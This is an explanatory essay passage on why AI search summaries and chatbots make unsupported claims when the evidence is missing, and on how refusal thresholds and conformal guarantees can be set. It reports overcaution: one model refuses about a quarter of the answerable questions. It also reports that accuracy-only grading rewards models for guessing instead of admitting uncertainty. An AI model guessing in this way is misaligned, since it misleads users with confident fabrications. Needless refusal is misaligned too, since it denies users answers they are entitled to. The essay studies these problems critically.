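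NewsGuard has a good reason to count a non-response as a failure. It tests claims already shown to be false, so a chatbot that declines to answer is usually withholding a correction it could have found. But "I can't confirm this" then counts the same in the fail rate as repeating the false claim. A developer who cared only about this score would never let a chatbot refuse, because even a guess has some chance of being right.

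Web search probably explains much of the change. In 2024 many chatbots couldn't look up recent events and told users so. Once they could search, they nearly always found something to base an answer on, including propaganda sites. Some of the earlier non-responses may have been policy refusals, since Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would answer about elections in 2024.

The rate also varied widely between chatbots. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude repeated false claims in response to 3 of 30 prompts (10%), while Inflection's chatbot did so for 17 (57%). Both answered every prompt, so Claude kept its rate low by debunking the claims rather than by refusing. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance alone.

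### Ordinary news questions

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, studied more ordinary questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The assistants refused to answer only about 0.5% of the questions.

A low refusal rate can be reasonable. Most of the questions were about prominent news stories with plenty of good reporting, so refusing would often have been a mistake. But the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. An earlier, smaller BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51%. In many of these cases, the remedy was for the assistant to use the available reporting more carefully, not to refuse.

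### Russian propaganda and data voids

*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on a topic where good sources are harder to find, using 13 prompts about claims associated with the Moscow-based Pravda network. About 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and about 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the material was disputed.

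Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots cited these sites mainly when reputable outlets had written little about a claim, and seldom when there was ordinary coverage. They think these data voids explain the citations better than "LLM grooming" does. Some observers believe Russia uses that tactic, flooding the web with such pages so that AI systems will absorb them.

The two explanations can both be true, because a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose, as Germain did with his hot dog ranking. Developers need to block the network if it can displace good sources, but if it gets through only when good sources are missing, the chatbot would do better to report that it found no reliable coverage. Thirteen prompts are too few to show which explanation holds for every subject.

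NewsGuard tested the same network in March 2025 and found that chatbots repeated its claims about a third of the time, far more than 5%. NewsGuard used different claims and more chatbots, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. The 5% figure is probably closer to what happens when someone simply asks about a rumour, and NewsGuard's figure to what happens when someone already believes it or wants to promote it.

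### Chatbots against search summaries

In August 2026, the American radio network NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines' AI summaries with 30 questions. The chatbots debunked false claims about three-quarters of the time. The search summaries did worse, and some search engines showed a summary far more often than others.

That last difference complicates any ranking. Suppose a search engine shows a summary for 10 of the 30 questions and debunks the claim in 8 of them. Its success rate is 80% if the tester counts only the summaries, and 27% if the tester counts every question. A search engine can raise the first figure by withholding uncertain summaries, but each one it withholds counts as an error in the second. Neither figure counts the links in the search results, which may give the user a good answer.

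Thirty questions is also a small sample. For a single chatbot that debunks three-quarters of them, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points in either direction, so a gap of two or three questions between products could easily be due to chance.

### Why the counts disagree

If the user in the treasurer case were told that none of the pages gave a reason for the dismissal, each of these tests would record the reply differently. Xu and colleagues would count it as an overview containing a claim that the pages may well support. The broadcasters might count it as a refusal. NewsGuard would probably count it as a non-response, and therefore a failure, if the prompt had been about the false story of theft. If the search engine showed only links instead, Xu and colleagues would count no overview.

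The choice of questions matters just as much. Trending searches are mostly names and short phrases that don't call for a summary, so it is normal for many of them to have no overview. NewsGuard picks questions on which a false answer is already circulating, which makes errors more likely than in everyday use. Broadcasters ask about stories they have covered. A system could do well on the broadcasters' questions and badly on NewsGuard's even if it refuses just as readily on both.

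A search engine can leave out its summary and still give the user a page of results, but a chatbot that declines to answer may leave the user with nothing. That gives its developer a stronger reason to make it answer. These products also change from month to month, so the overviews of spring 2026 can't show how well the checks Google described in November work.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a review by an American nonprofit that rates technology for children, found that AI Overviews and AI Mode answered the same question differently from one search to the next. A tester who asks each question once may therefore record a refusal or a false claim that would not have appeared a minute later. The review also found that both products presented right and wrong answers with the same confidence.

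To test whether a system holds back at the right times, a tester would have to save the passages it retrieved, judge whether they were sufficient, and repeat each question several times. The tester could then count answers given despite insufficient passages separately from refusals given despite sufficient ones. A total refusal rate can't distinguish these errors, because a system that refuses 10% of questions may be refusing the right ones or the wrong ones.

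## Why does a language model write a summary when the evidence is missing?

A model may write an unsupported summary because the request implies there is something to report, because its training supplies a plausible answer, or because developers reward models that guess. Researchers have at least some direct evidence for each of these causes. Companies may also want their products to answer every query, but the evidence for that is mostly indirect.

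### Requests that assume an answer

A user who asks why the council dismissed its treasurer assumes that the council dismissed her and that somebody recorded the reason. The most obvious way for the model to comply is to give a reason.

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested what models do when such an assumption is false. They used two collections of 500 documents, one of news articles and one of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the documents from lists of separate pieces of information, so the researchers knew what each document contained. For each of 250 sets of these documents, they asked the models to summarize a subtopic that suited the theme but that no document in the set discussed. They also told the models to write "No insights found" if nothing was relevant.

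The five models often wrote a summary when the evidence was missing, even though they had permission to refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 79.35% of cases with conversations, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Meta's Llama 3.1 did best, but it still wrote a summary in about 29% of cases with news articles. Without permission to refuse, the models would probably have written even more summaries. Companies have since replaced all five models, so these rates don't describe current ones.

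The models also became less likely to refuse as the number of documents rose from two to ten, especially with conversations. Extra documents probably gave them more related material to write about. If so, a summarizer that retrieves more pages on a topic may be more likely to answer even when none of the pages contains the answer.

These summaries may have drawn at least partly on the documents. Belem and colleagues separately checked more than 700 statements from ordinary summaries of two documents, and classed at most 9% of any model's errors as fabrications. Far more often, the statement was too general to be useful, off the subtopic, or redundant. A model that can't find the requested subtopic may therefore summarize whatever is nearby. In the treasurer case, that would be the story about the other town, which a reader could easily take as an answer.

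The format of a request can also carry assumptions. *CARPAS* (2025) examined summaries that cover a list of aspects supplied in advance, and found that models put "unconditional faith" in the number of aspects on the list. It proposes estimating how many aspects the documents cover before writing the summary. A template with the heading "Reasons for the dismissal" could cause the same problem, because it gives the model a section to fill.

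Some newer models have the same weakness when they answer questions from supplied documents. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When the evidence was insufficient, many wrote plausible material that the documents didn't support. Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at declining to answer in these cases, but it also refused about 26% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. The benchmark doesn't repeat Belem and colleagues' experiment, so we can't use it to estimate how much the rates they found would change with newer models.

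### Filling the gap from training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on the text so far and the patterns it learned in training. That text includes any retrieved pages, which make words that match them more likely. If no page contains the fact the summary needs, the model still calculates probabilities and picks a token. It writes that the fact is missing only if training has made that reply likely enough.

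Suppose the summarizer has written "The council dismissed its treasurer because". News stories about dismissed treasurers often involve missing money, so words about theft are likely to come next. The two reprints also mention theft, so nobody could tell from the summary whether the claim came from them or from what the model learned in training. A developer could check by removing both pages and running the request again. If the model still wrote about "financial irregularities", it would be relying on what usually happens to dismissed treasurers, because it would have no source about this one.

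What a model learned in training can also be out of date. The model may have learned the name of a treasurer who left years ago, and it might attach that name to the vacancy because the council's notice doesn't give one. It may also include a scandal from a bigger town with a similar name.

A designer can't simply forbid a model from using what it learned in training. In Joren and colleagues' example about Ali, the system has to use the fact that no train runs from Texas to France. General knowledge like this helps a model interpret its sources, whereas a recalled fact about the treasurer would replace them.

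A model can confuse two people even when it knows the relevant facts about both. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies that could fit either of two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. It may still pick Einstein because so much text links his name to relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of well-known models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had only the candidates' names to choose from. In many of the cases where a model chose wrongly, it answered correctly when the researchers asked about the deciding fact separately.

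Hu and colleagues attribute this to how often each association occurs in training text. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one depend mainly on the ratio of those frequencies. If the training text described the bigger town's scandal 50 times and our treasurer's departure once, the model would favour the bigger town by roughly 50 to 1. But this assumes that nothing in the prompt makes one candidate more plausible than the other, and a retrieved page that names the right town should make that town more plausible. The experiment shows that a model can mix people up even when it has learned the correct facts. The researchers switched off web search, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens when the model has pages to read.

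Retrieval isn't a reliable cure, because, as Joren and colleagues found, insufficient passages can lead to more errors than no passages at all.

### Scores that reward guessing

Training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their argument has four steps:

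1. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".
2. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, it earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. A guess can't score lower, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.
3. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and the models they release.
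4. They therefore tend to end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a false statement. In several of the benchmarks, another language model does the grading, so a confident wrong answer might sometimes be marked correct.

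In a journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add an experiment. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. They then added a check in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers in this table follow from the scores they report.

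| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The ranking of the models depends on the scoring as well. Claude Opus 4.5 comes last on accuracy, 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4, but it moves ahead of both if each wrong answer costs a point. (The researchers used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison of the models.)

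In another test, the penalty for a wrong answer was stated in the question. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better to refuse every question. Perhaps training had made them guess regardless of instructions, or perhaps they took the penalty into account but overestimated their chances of being right.

These tests use factual questions, while a summary is a longer text with many claims. The incentive still applies to a system that searches first because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. NewsGuard's fail rate creates the same incentive.

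A reward designed for summaries can have a similar gap. *MaxIM* (2026) considers a summarizer that developers reward only for how well its text predicts some outcome of interest. If each summary combines useful material from the documents with details the model made up without consulting them, removing the made-up details leaves the prediction exactly as good, so the reward doesn't change. For instance, if the score depended only on whether a reader could tell that the treasurer's post was vacant, "The post is vacant" and "The post is vacant after a theft" would earn the same score. This is a mathematical argument, and it applies only if nothing else in the training penalizes invention.

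### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict the words in a huge collection of text, before developers train it to be a helpful assistant. They prove that a model can produce false statements even if it learns only from true ones.

The proof turns writing into a sorting task. The model is given a mixture of true statements and random false ones, and any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability counts as true. Its error rate when writing is then at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus some correction terms. A model can sort correct spellings from incorrect ones well because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen the date can't tell it from the 364 wrong ones.

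The proof gives a minimum error rate for such facts. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), but it did not account for questions or "I don't know" as an answer. The result relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates how likely the next item is to be new. If many people's birthdays appear just once in a text collection, many other people's probably don't appear at all.

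In symbols, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is. Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then *s* is 0.20 and *E* is 364. The two middle terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements and the same *s*, the guaranteed minimum would be about 8%, because the third term is much larger.

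The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to make matters worse.
- Each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, so there is no pattern to learn.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- Users ask questions with the same frequencies as the training examples, which the authors concede is unrealistic.
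- The model is well calibrated, as pretrained models tend to be. Later training often changes this.

For country capitals, which appear often, *s* is close to zero, so the formula doesn't guarantee any errors. Facts in town meeting notes, by contrast, are likely to appear only once, according to the journal version. The treasurer's departure is such a fact. If the council's minutes were in the training text at all, they might have appeared only once, so a summarizer would be unwise to rely on the model's memory of them.

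### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't have to make things up, though some people have read results like these as proof that they always will. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it wouldn't be calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. The minimum therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, and a developer can get below it by training the model to refuse.

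Another objection is that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a statement counts as a fact simply because it belongs to the body of text from which the training documents come (*Innovation*, 2026). For a model trained on Wikipedia, "hallucination" then means any statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The later papers avoid this definition by dividing statements abstractly into valid and erroneous, but they assume that all the training text is valid. Neither approach explains a summarizer that faithfully repeats a false source, such as Germain's hot dog ranking.

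The theorem about facts that appear once also doesn't cover the errors found by Hu and colleagues, in which some models chose the wrong scientist despite knowing the deciding fact. The broader argument allows for such errors, because Kalai and colleagues also list "poor models" as a cause. Their example is references to books and articles, which models often invent even though publications tend to be mentioned in many places.

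The third step, from benchmark scores to the behaviour of actual products, is the weakest. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The later experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting one check, but it doesn't show that any developer has rejected such a check for that reason. Companies can also use private tests that penalize errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, so a company can reduce hallucinations without any change to the popular benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that a more careful model still looks worse on the popular leaderboards, which makes it harder to adopt.

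Better reasoning alone does not seem to solve the problem. *EARS* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline, as evidence that even strong reasoning models frequently answer them. This result fits the argument about rewards, but it could also occur because models fail to notice that a question has no answer.

### Commercial pressure

A user who gets no answer from one chatbot may try another, so companies have a reason to make their products answer. This plausibly affects how they train models and where they set thresholds for refusing, but that is an inference about their motives.

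Public evidence of pressure to answer is mixed. Refusals disappeared from NewsGuard's audits, which would fit such pressure, but web search could also explain the change. Google shows no AI overview for most trending searches, which seems inconsistent with a policy of answering everything.

In a published ranking that Kalai and colleagues quote, OpenAI puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. A developer who followed it would treat errors as worse than refusals, whereas most benchmarks treat them as equally bad. But the ranking doesn't measure how much worse a wrong answer is. If a right answer gained one point, a wrong answer lost a tenth of a point and no answer scored zero, guessing would raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above about 9%. A model could then guess most of the time under scoring that follows OpenAI's ranking.

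## How sure should a summarizer be before it answers?

How sure a summarizer should be before it answers depends on the harm a wrong answer would do and the harm a refusal would do. The 9% threshold for guessing under OpenAI's ranking comes from a general rule that combines the two.

### The refusal rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores −*c* and a refusal scores −*r*. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, while refusing earns −*r*. Answering is better if

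*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > −*r*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*c* − *r*)/(1 + *c*)

If refusing carries no penalty (*r* = 0), the system should answer when it is more than 50% sure for a wrong-answer penalty of *c* = 1, 75% sure for *c* = 3 and 90% sure for *c* = 9. Penalizing refusals lowers the threshold, so with *c* = 3 and *r* = 1 it is 50% instead of 75%. If a refusal is penalized as much as a wrong answer (*r* = *c*), the threshold is zero and the system should always answer.

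The rule goes back to Chow, who described it for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the usual version, a right answer has no penalty, an error has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty somewhere in between. The system refuses when its chance of error is greater than the refusal penalty. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) expresses the same condition in terms of confidence, with the system refusing if the probability of the best answer is no higher than 1 minus the refusal penalty. In the scores above, a wrong answer is 1 + *c* points worse than a right one and a refusal is 1 + *r* points worse, so the refusal penalty on this scale is (1 + *r*)/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 3 and *r* = 0, the penalty is 1/4, so the system refuses when its chance of error is above 25%.

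In the treasurer case, suppose the system estimates a 60% chance that theft was the reason. With *c* = 1 and *r* = 0, it should answer, even though it would be accusing a named person of theft with a 40% chance of being wrong. Most people would call that reckless, which suggests that *c* = 1 is far too low for an accusation of crime.

### Coverage and selective risk

The rule applies to one request at a time. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define two quantities that describe how a system performs over many requests. Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

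Imagine a summarizer that answers 100 requests and gives each answer a confidence score. It gives 40 answers a score of 0.95, 30 a score of 0.8, 20 a score of 0.6 and 10 a score of 0.3. The summarizer is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for the other scores. We can expect 2 errors in the first group, 6 in the second, 8 in the third and 7 in the last.

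| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (answers everything) | 100% | 23 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 16 | 17.8% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 8 | 11.4% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 2 | 5% |

These are four points on the system's risk-coverage curve. The curve shows what each cut would achieve, but the choice among them depends on the costs. With a cut at 0.8, for instance, the system gives 62 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so for *c* = 3 and *r* = 0 it scores 62 − 24 = 38. This table gives the totals for several costs, with the best in each column in bold:

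| Lowest confidence answered | *c* = 1, *r* = 0 | *c* = 3, *r* = 0 | *c* = 9, *r* = 0 | *c* = 3, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54 | 8 | −130 | 8 |
| 0.6 | **58** | 26 | −70 | **16** |
| 0.8 | 54 | **38** | −10 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 32 | **20** | −28 |

The best cutoffs agree with the formula. For *c* = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so the system should answer the group at 0.8 but not the group at 0.6. For *c* = 9, it should answer only the group at 0.95, and a cutoff of 0.8 scores less than the zero it would get by refusing all 100 requests. When each refusal loses a point, the best cutoff for *c* = 3 drops to 0.6.

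A low error rate means little unless the coverage is reported too. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, uses *c* = 1 and *r* = 0 to score its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model got wrong or declined. On the company's *All evaluations* page, two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest, at 8%. It probably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions.

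A system can avoid all errors by refusing every request, and sometimes that is the only way. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, even for some simple classifiers, there are cases in which a system that must never make a mistake has to reject every input. A developer who promises zero errors may therefore have to build a summarizer that never answers.

### Choosing a target error rate instead

The harm from a wrong answer or a refusal can be hard to put into numbers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of comparing an autopilot's errors with its decisions to hand control back to the driver. The two harms may not even share a unit. A wrong answer in a health summary might damage someone's health, while a refusal might mean ten more minutes of searching.

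A developer can instead set a maximum selective risk and let the system answer as many requests as it can within that limit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this leads to the same kind of strategy as Chow's costs. The system answers when its chance of error is below some cut-off, refuses when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it is exactly at the cut-off. With a limit of 15%, our summarizer would answer the 70 requests in the top two groups and a random 10 of the 20 at 0.6, which gives 12 errors in 80 answers.

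But a target for the average error rate lets easy requests make up for hard ones. Suppose our summarizer also receives 1,000 easy requests and is 99% sure of each answer. If it answers all 1,100, it makes about 33 errors, or 3%. It can meet a 5% target while answering the ten requests at 0.3, most of which it will get wrong. The cost rule with *c* = 3 and *r* = 0 would refuse those ten however many easy requests came with them. This matters for search engines because people ask them many easy questions. A company that prefers a target should at least set a separate one for each type of question, and probably also a minimum confidence.

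### When the confidence scores are wrong

The rule for when to answer works only if the system's probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose it rates 30 answers at 0.8, but only 60% of them are right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 (*c* = 3), and a refusal scores 0 (*r* = 0), then giving those 30 answers loses 18 points instead of gaining the 6 expected at 80% accuracy.

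*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also warns against using the rule with estimated scores. For a summarizer, the equivalent would be a separate threshold for each subject, such as sports or medicine, based on how often the system is right about that subject.

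Retrieval can make the problem worse. *NOVA* (2026) measured how confident models said they were when given a passage containing the answer, either alone or with other passages. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident on average, even though those passages contained no evidence. Passages with false information harmed calibration most. The answer was available in these tests, so they don't directly cover cases where there are too few relevant sources. But in those cases, a search that always returns *k* passages will include irrelevant ones, and if the effect carries over, they will make the model more confident when it should be less so.

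As long as higher scores tend to go with better answers, a developer can find a threshold by counting errors on test cases. This works wherever the scores come from, even if the scores themselves aren't accurate.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method turns such a count into a guarantee. For a summarizer, it would work like this:

1. Collect requests like those the system will receive, have it answer all of them, and have graders mark each answer right or wrong.
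2. Sort the answers by confidence.
3. Try a threshold in the middle and count the errors among the answers above it.
4. Calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
5. If that rate is below the target, try a lower threshold so that the system answers more. If it isn't, try a higher one.
6. Repeat until the search has narrowed to a single threshold.

The fourth step matters because a summarizer can do well on a small test by luck. Two errors in 40 answers is 5%, but with 95% confidence we can say only that the true error rate is below about 15%. With 20 errors in 400 answers, which is also 5%, the limit falls to about 7%.

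If graders find no errors in *n* answers, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this shortcut, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works because a system with error rate *e* gets *n* answers right in a row with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *e* is close to 3/*n*. So if a summarizer makes no errors in 300 answered test cases, its error rate is below about 1%. Refused requests don't count towards the 300, so a system that answers 40% of requests would need to be tested on 750.

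Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. The paper also advises checking how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for harm. Summaries need the same check, since graders who miss errors will also report zero.

The rule of three is valid only if the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the results. A developer who tries ten thresholds and keeps one with a clean record has had ten chances to get that record by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing the allowed chance of failure by the number of thresholds tried. With this correction for ten thresholds, 300 answers without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1.8%.

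They tested the method on image recognition, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Their network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it had to answer everything. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence, and used about 5,000 pictures to set the threshold. On a separate set of pictures, the system answered 79% and got 0.92% of those wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies much the same method to language models answering questions.

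### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a guarantee of a different sort. The developer defines a loss for each request, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or a refusal, and then chooses the least cautious threshold for which

(total loss on the *n* test cases + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *B* is the largest possible loss on one case and *α* is the target. In effect, the developer adds one imaginary request that goes as badly as possible, and checks that the average is still acceptable.

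If we use our 100 requests as the test cases and set a target of 10%, a cut at 0.6 fails because (16 + 1)/101 is 16.8%. A cut at 0.8 passes because (8 + 1)/101 is 8.9%. The next request then has at most a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer. But that limit applies to all requests, including refused ones. Among the answers users see, 11.4% are wrong, which is above the target.

The method can't control selective risk directly, because it requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, and selective risk can rise. Suppose a popular myth causes 4 errors among a system's 40 most confident answers, and the next 30 answers contain none. Raising the threshold to drop those 30 increases the selective risk from 5.7% (4 of 70) to 10% (4 of 40).

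Two papers from 2026 address this gap. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the selective risk can exceed the target by an amount that depends on how far the threshold moves when one test case is removed. With a 5% target, 999 test cases and a threshold that moves by up to five places in the ranking on average, the limit on the risk is about 6%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which an earlier method accepts thresholds that meet the target on the test cases but miss it on new ones. Its proposed fix starts from a cautious threshold that was shown to be safe on separate data, and loosens it only by a limited number of steps. On three sets of questions, this let the system answer more than the safe threshold alone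 did, but the gain was small when the safe threshold had little margin.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds with high probability for the particular threshold the developer ends up with, while conformal risk control guarantees only that the error is acceptable on average over all the test sets the developer might have drawn. A company that builds one test set and deploys one threshold to millions of people would probably prefer the first guarantee.

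### When new requests differ from the test cases

Both guarantees assume that new requests resemble the test cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv require that all of them be drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Conformal methods need only the slightly weaker property of exchangeability, which means that the order of the test cases and the new request makes no statistical difference. Breaking news violates both assumptions.

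A guarantee on selective risk can fail when the mix of requests changes. Suppose on a busy news day our summarizer answers 10 requests at 0.95 and 60 at 0.8, instead of 40 and 30. Its selective risk rises from 11.4% to 17.9%, so any guarantee of 12% fails. The cost rule still works in this case, because an answer at 0.8 is still right 80% of the time and therefore worth giving for *c* = 3.

The cost rule also fails if the meaning of the scores changes. In the first hours after a shooting, dozens of pages may repeat one false rumour, and their agreement could make the system very confident. Suppose 5% of answers above a 0.95 cutoff are normally wrong, but a fifth of today's answers concern the shooting and 40% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is then 12%, and most of the errors are about the story people most want to know about.

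In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. Their system filtered out individual claims that scored below a threshold. When they set the threshold using claims from a different model, the share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more outputs empty.

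The usual remedy is to collect new test cases and reset the threshold. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that a shift in the data requires this, and adds that "retrieval failure invalidates the evidence premise". But in the first hours of a news event, nobody can mark the answers right or wrong because the facts aren't known yet. A developer would do better to detect breaking stories and apply a separate rule to them, such as showing only links, than to rely on a threshold set on ordinary news. Planted pages like Germain's raise a similar problem, since someone can create them after the developer has finished testing.

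### What counts as an error in a summary

So far we have treated each answer as either right or wrong, but a summary contains many claims. If a summary has ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on whether we count individual claims or whole summaries. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims in AI Overviews were unsupported, but 58.1% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

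Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use the strict definition, under which an output is correct only if every claim in it holds. They delete claims whose certainty falls below a threshold instead of refusing the whole output. For each test output, they find the lowest threshold at and above which no false claims remain. They then choose a threshold high enough for the desired share of outputs. For a 90% target with 99 test outputs, that is the 90th lowest of the 99 thresholds. With GPT-4, this method raised the share of fully correct biographies from 30% to 80% and kept most of the claims.

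Filtering can leave much less content when the sources are retrieved and the target is stricter. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied a similar filter to two older, small models that searched in several stages. At a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of responses were fully supported, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without the filter. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and 9.7% to 51.4% of responses had any content left, depending on the model and the question set.

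An empty response counts as fully supported, so all the failures came from non-empty responses. In the worst case, only 9.7% of responses had content, and at least 2.8% of all responses contained an unsupported claim, so at least 29% of the non-empty responses had one, despite the 95% target. The small test set probably made the filter harsher. Rehman and Yeh had 30 calibration examples at a time, and with so few, a 95% target requires the strictest threshold that any of them needed.

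Chen and colleagues propose better measures, including the share of outputs that keep at least one claim and the share that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. Deleting claims can also spoil the ones that remain, because claims in a text depend on each other. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining text to be both coherent and factual. If a summarizer deletes the claim that the council accused its treasurer of theft, it can't keep the sentence "She denies it."

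A developer can also apply the cost rule claim by claim, giving each claim its own *c* and omitting any that falls below its threshold. This helps when the claims in a summary differ in importance. In the treasurer case, the system might be 97% sure that the post is vacant and 60% sure that theft was the reason. With *c* = 1 for the vacancy and *c* = 9 for the theft, it would report the vacancy and omit the theft. If no claim passes, the system refuses to answer. Omissions can also do harm, which *r* can represent. Leaving out a warning that a medicine is dangerous in pregnancy could do more harm than getting its launch date wrong.

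The graders also have to decide whether an error means a false claim or an unsupported one. If they check only whether the cited pages support each claim, the advice to eat rocks passes, and the guarantee doesn't cover whether claims are true. If they check only truth, a lucky guess from the model's parametric knowledge counts as a success. For a summarizer that cites its sources, a claim should pass both checks.

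### Who should set the cost of a wrong answer

At present, the developer usually decides how heavily to weigh a wrong answer, often without stating a number. Choosing a confidence threshold *t* still sets that weight, because the rule can be rearranged to give *c* = (*t* + *r*)/(1 − *t*). If a company's system answers health questions when it is 60% sure, and the company treats refusals as harmless (*r* = 0), it is acting as if a wrong answer does only 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

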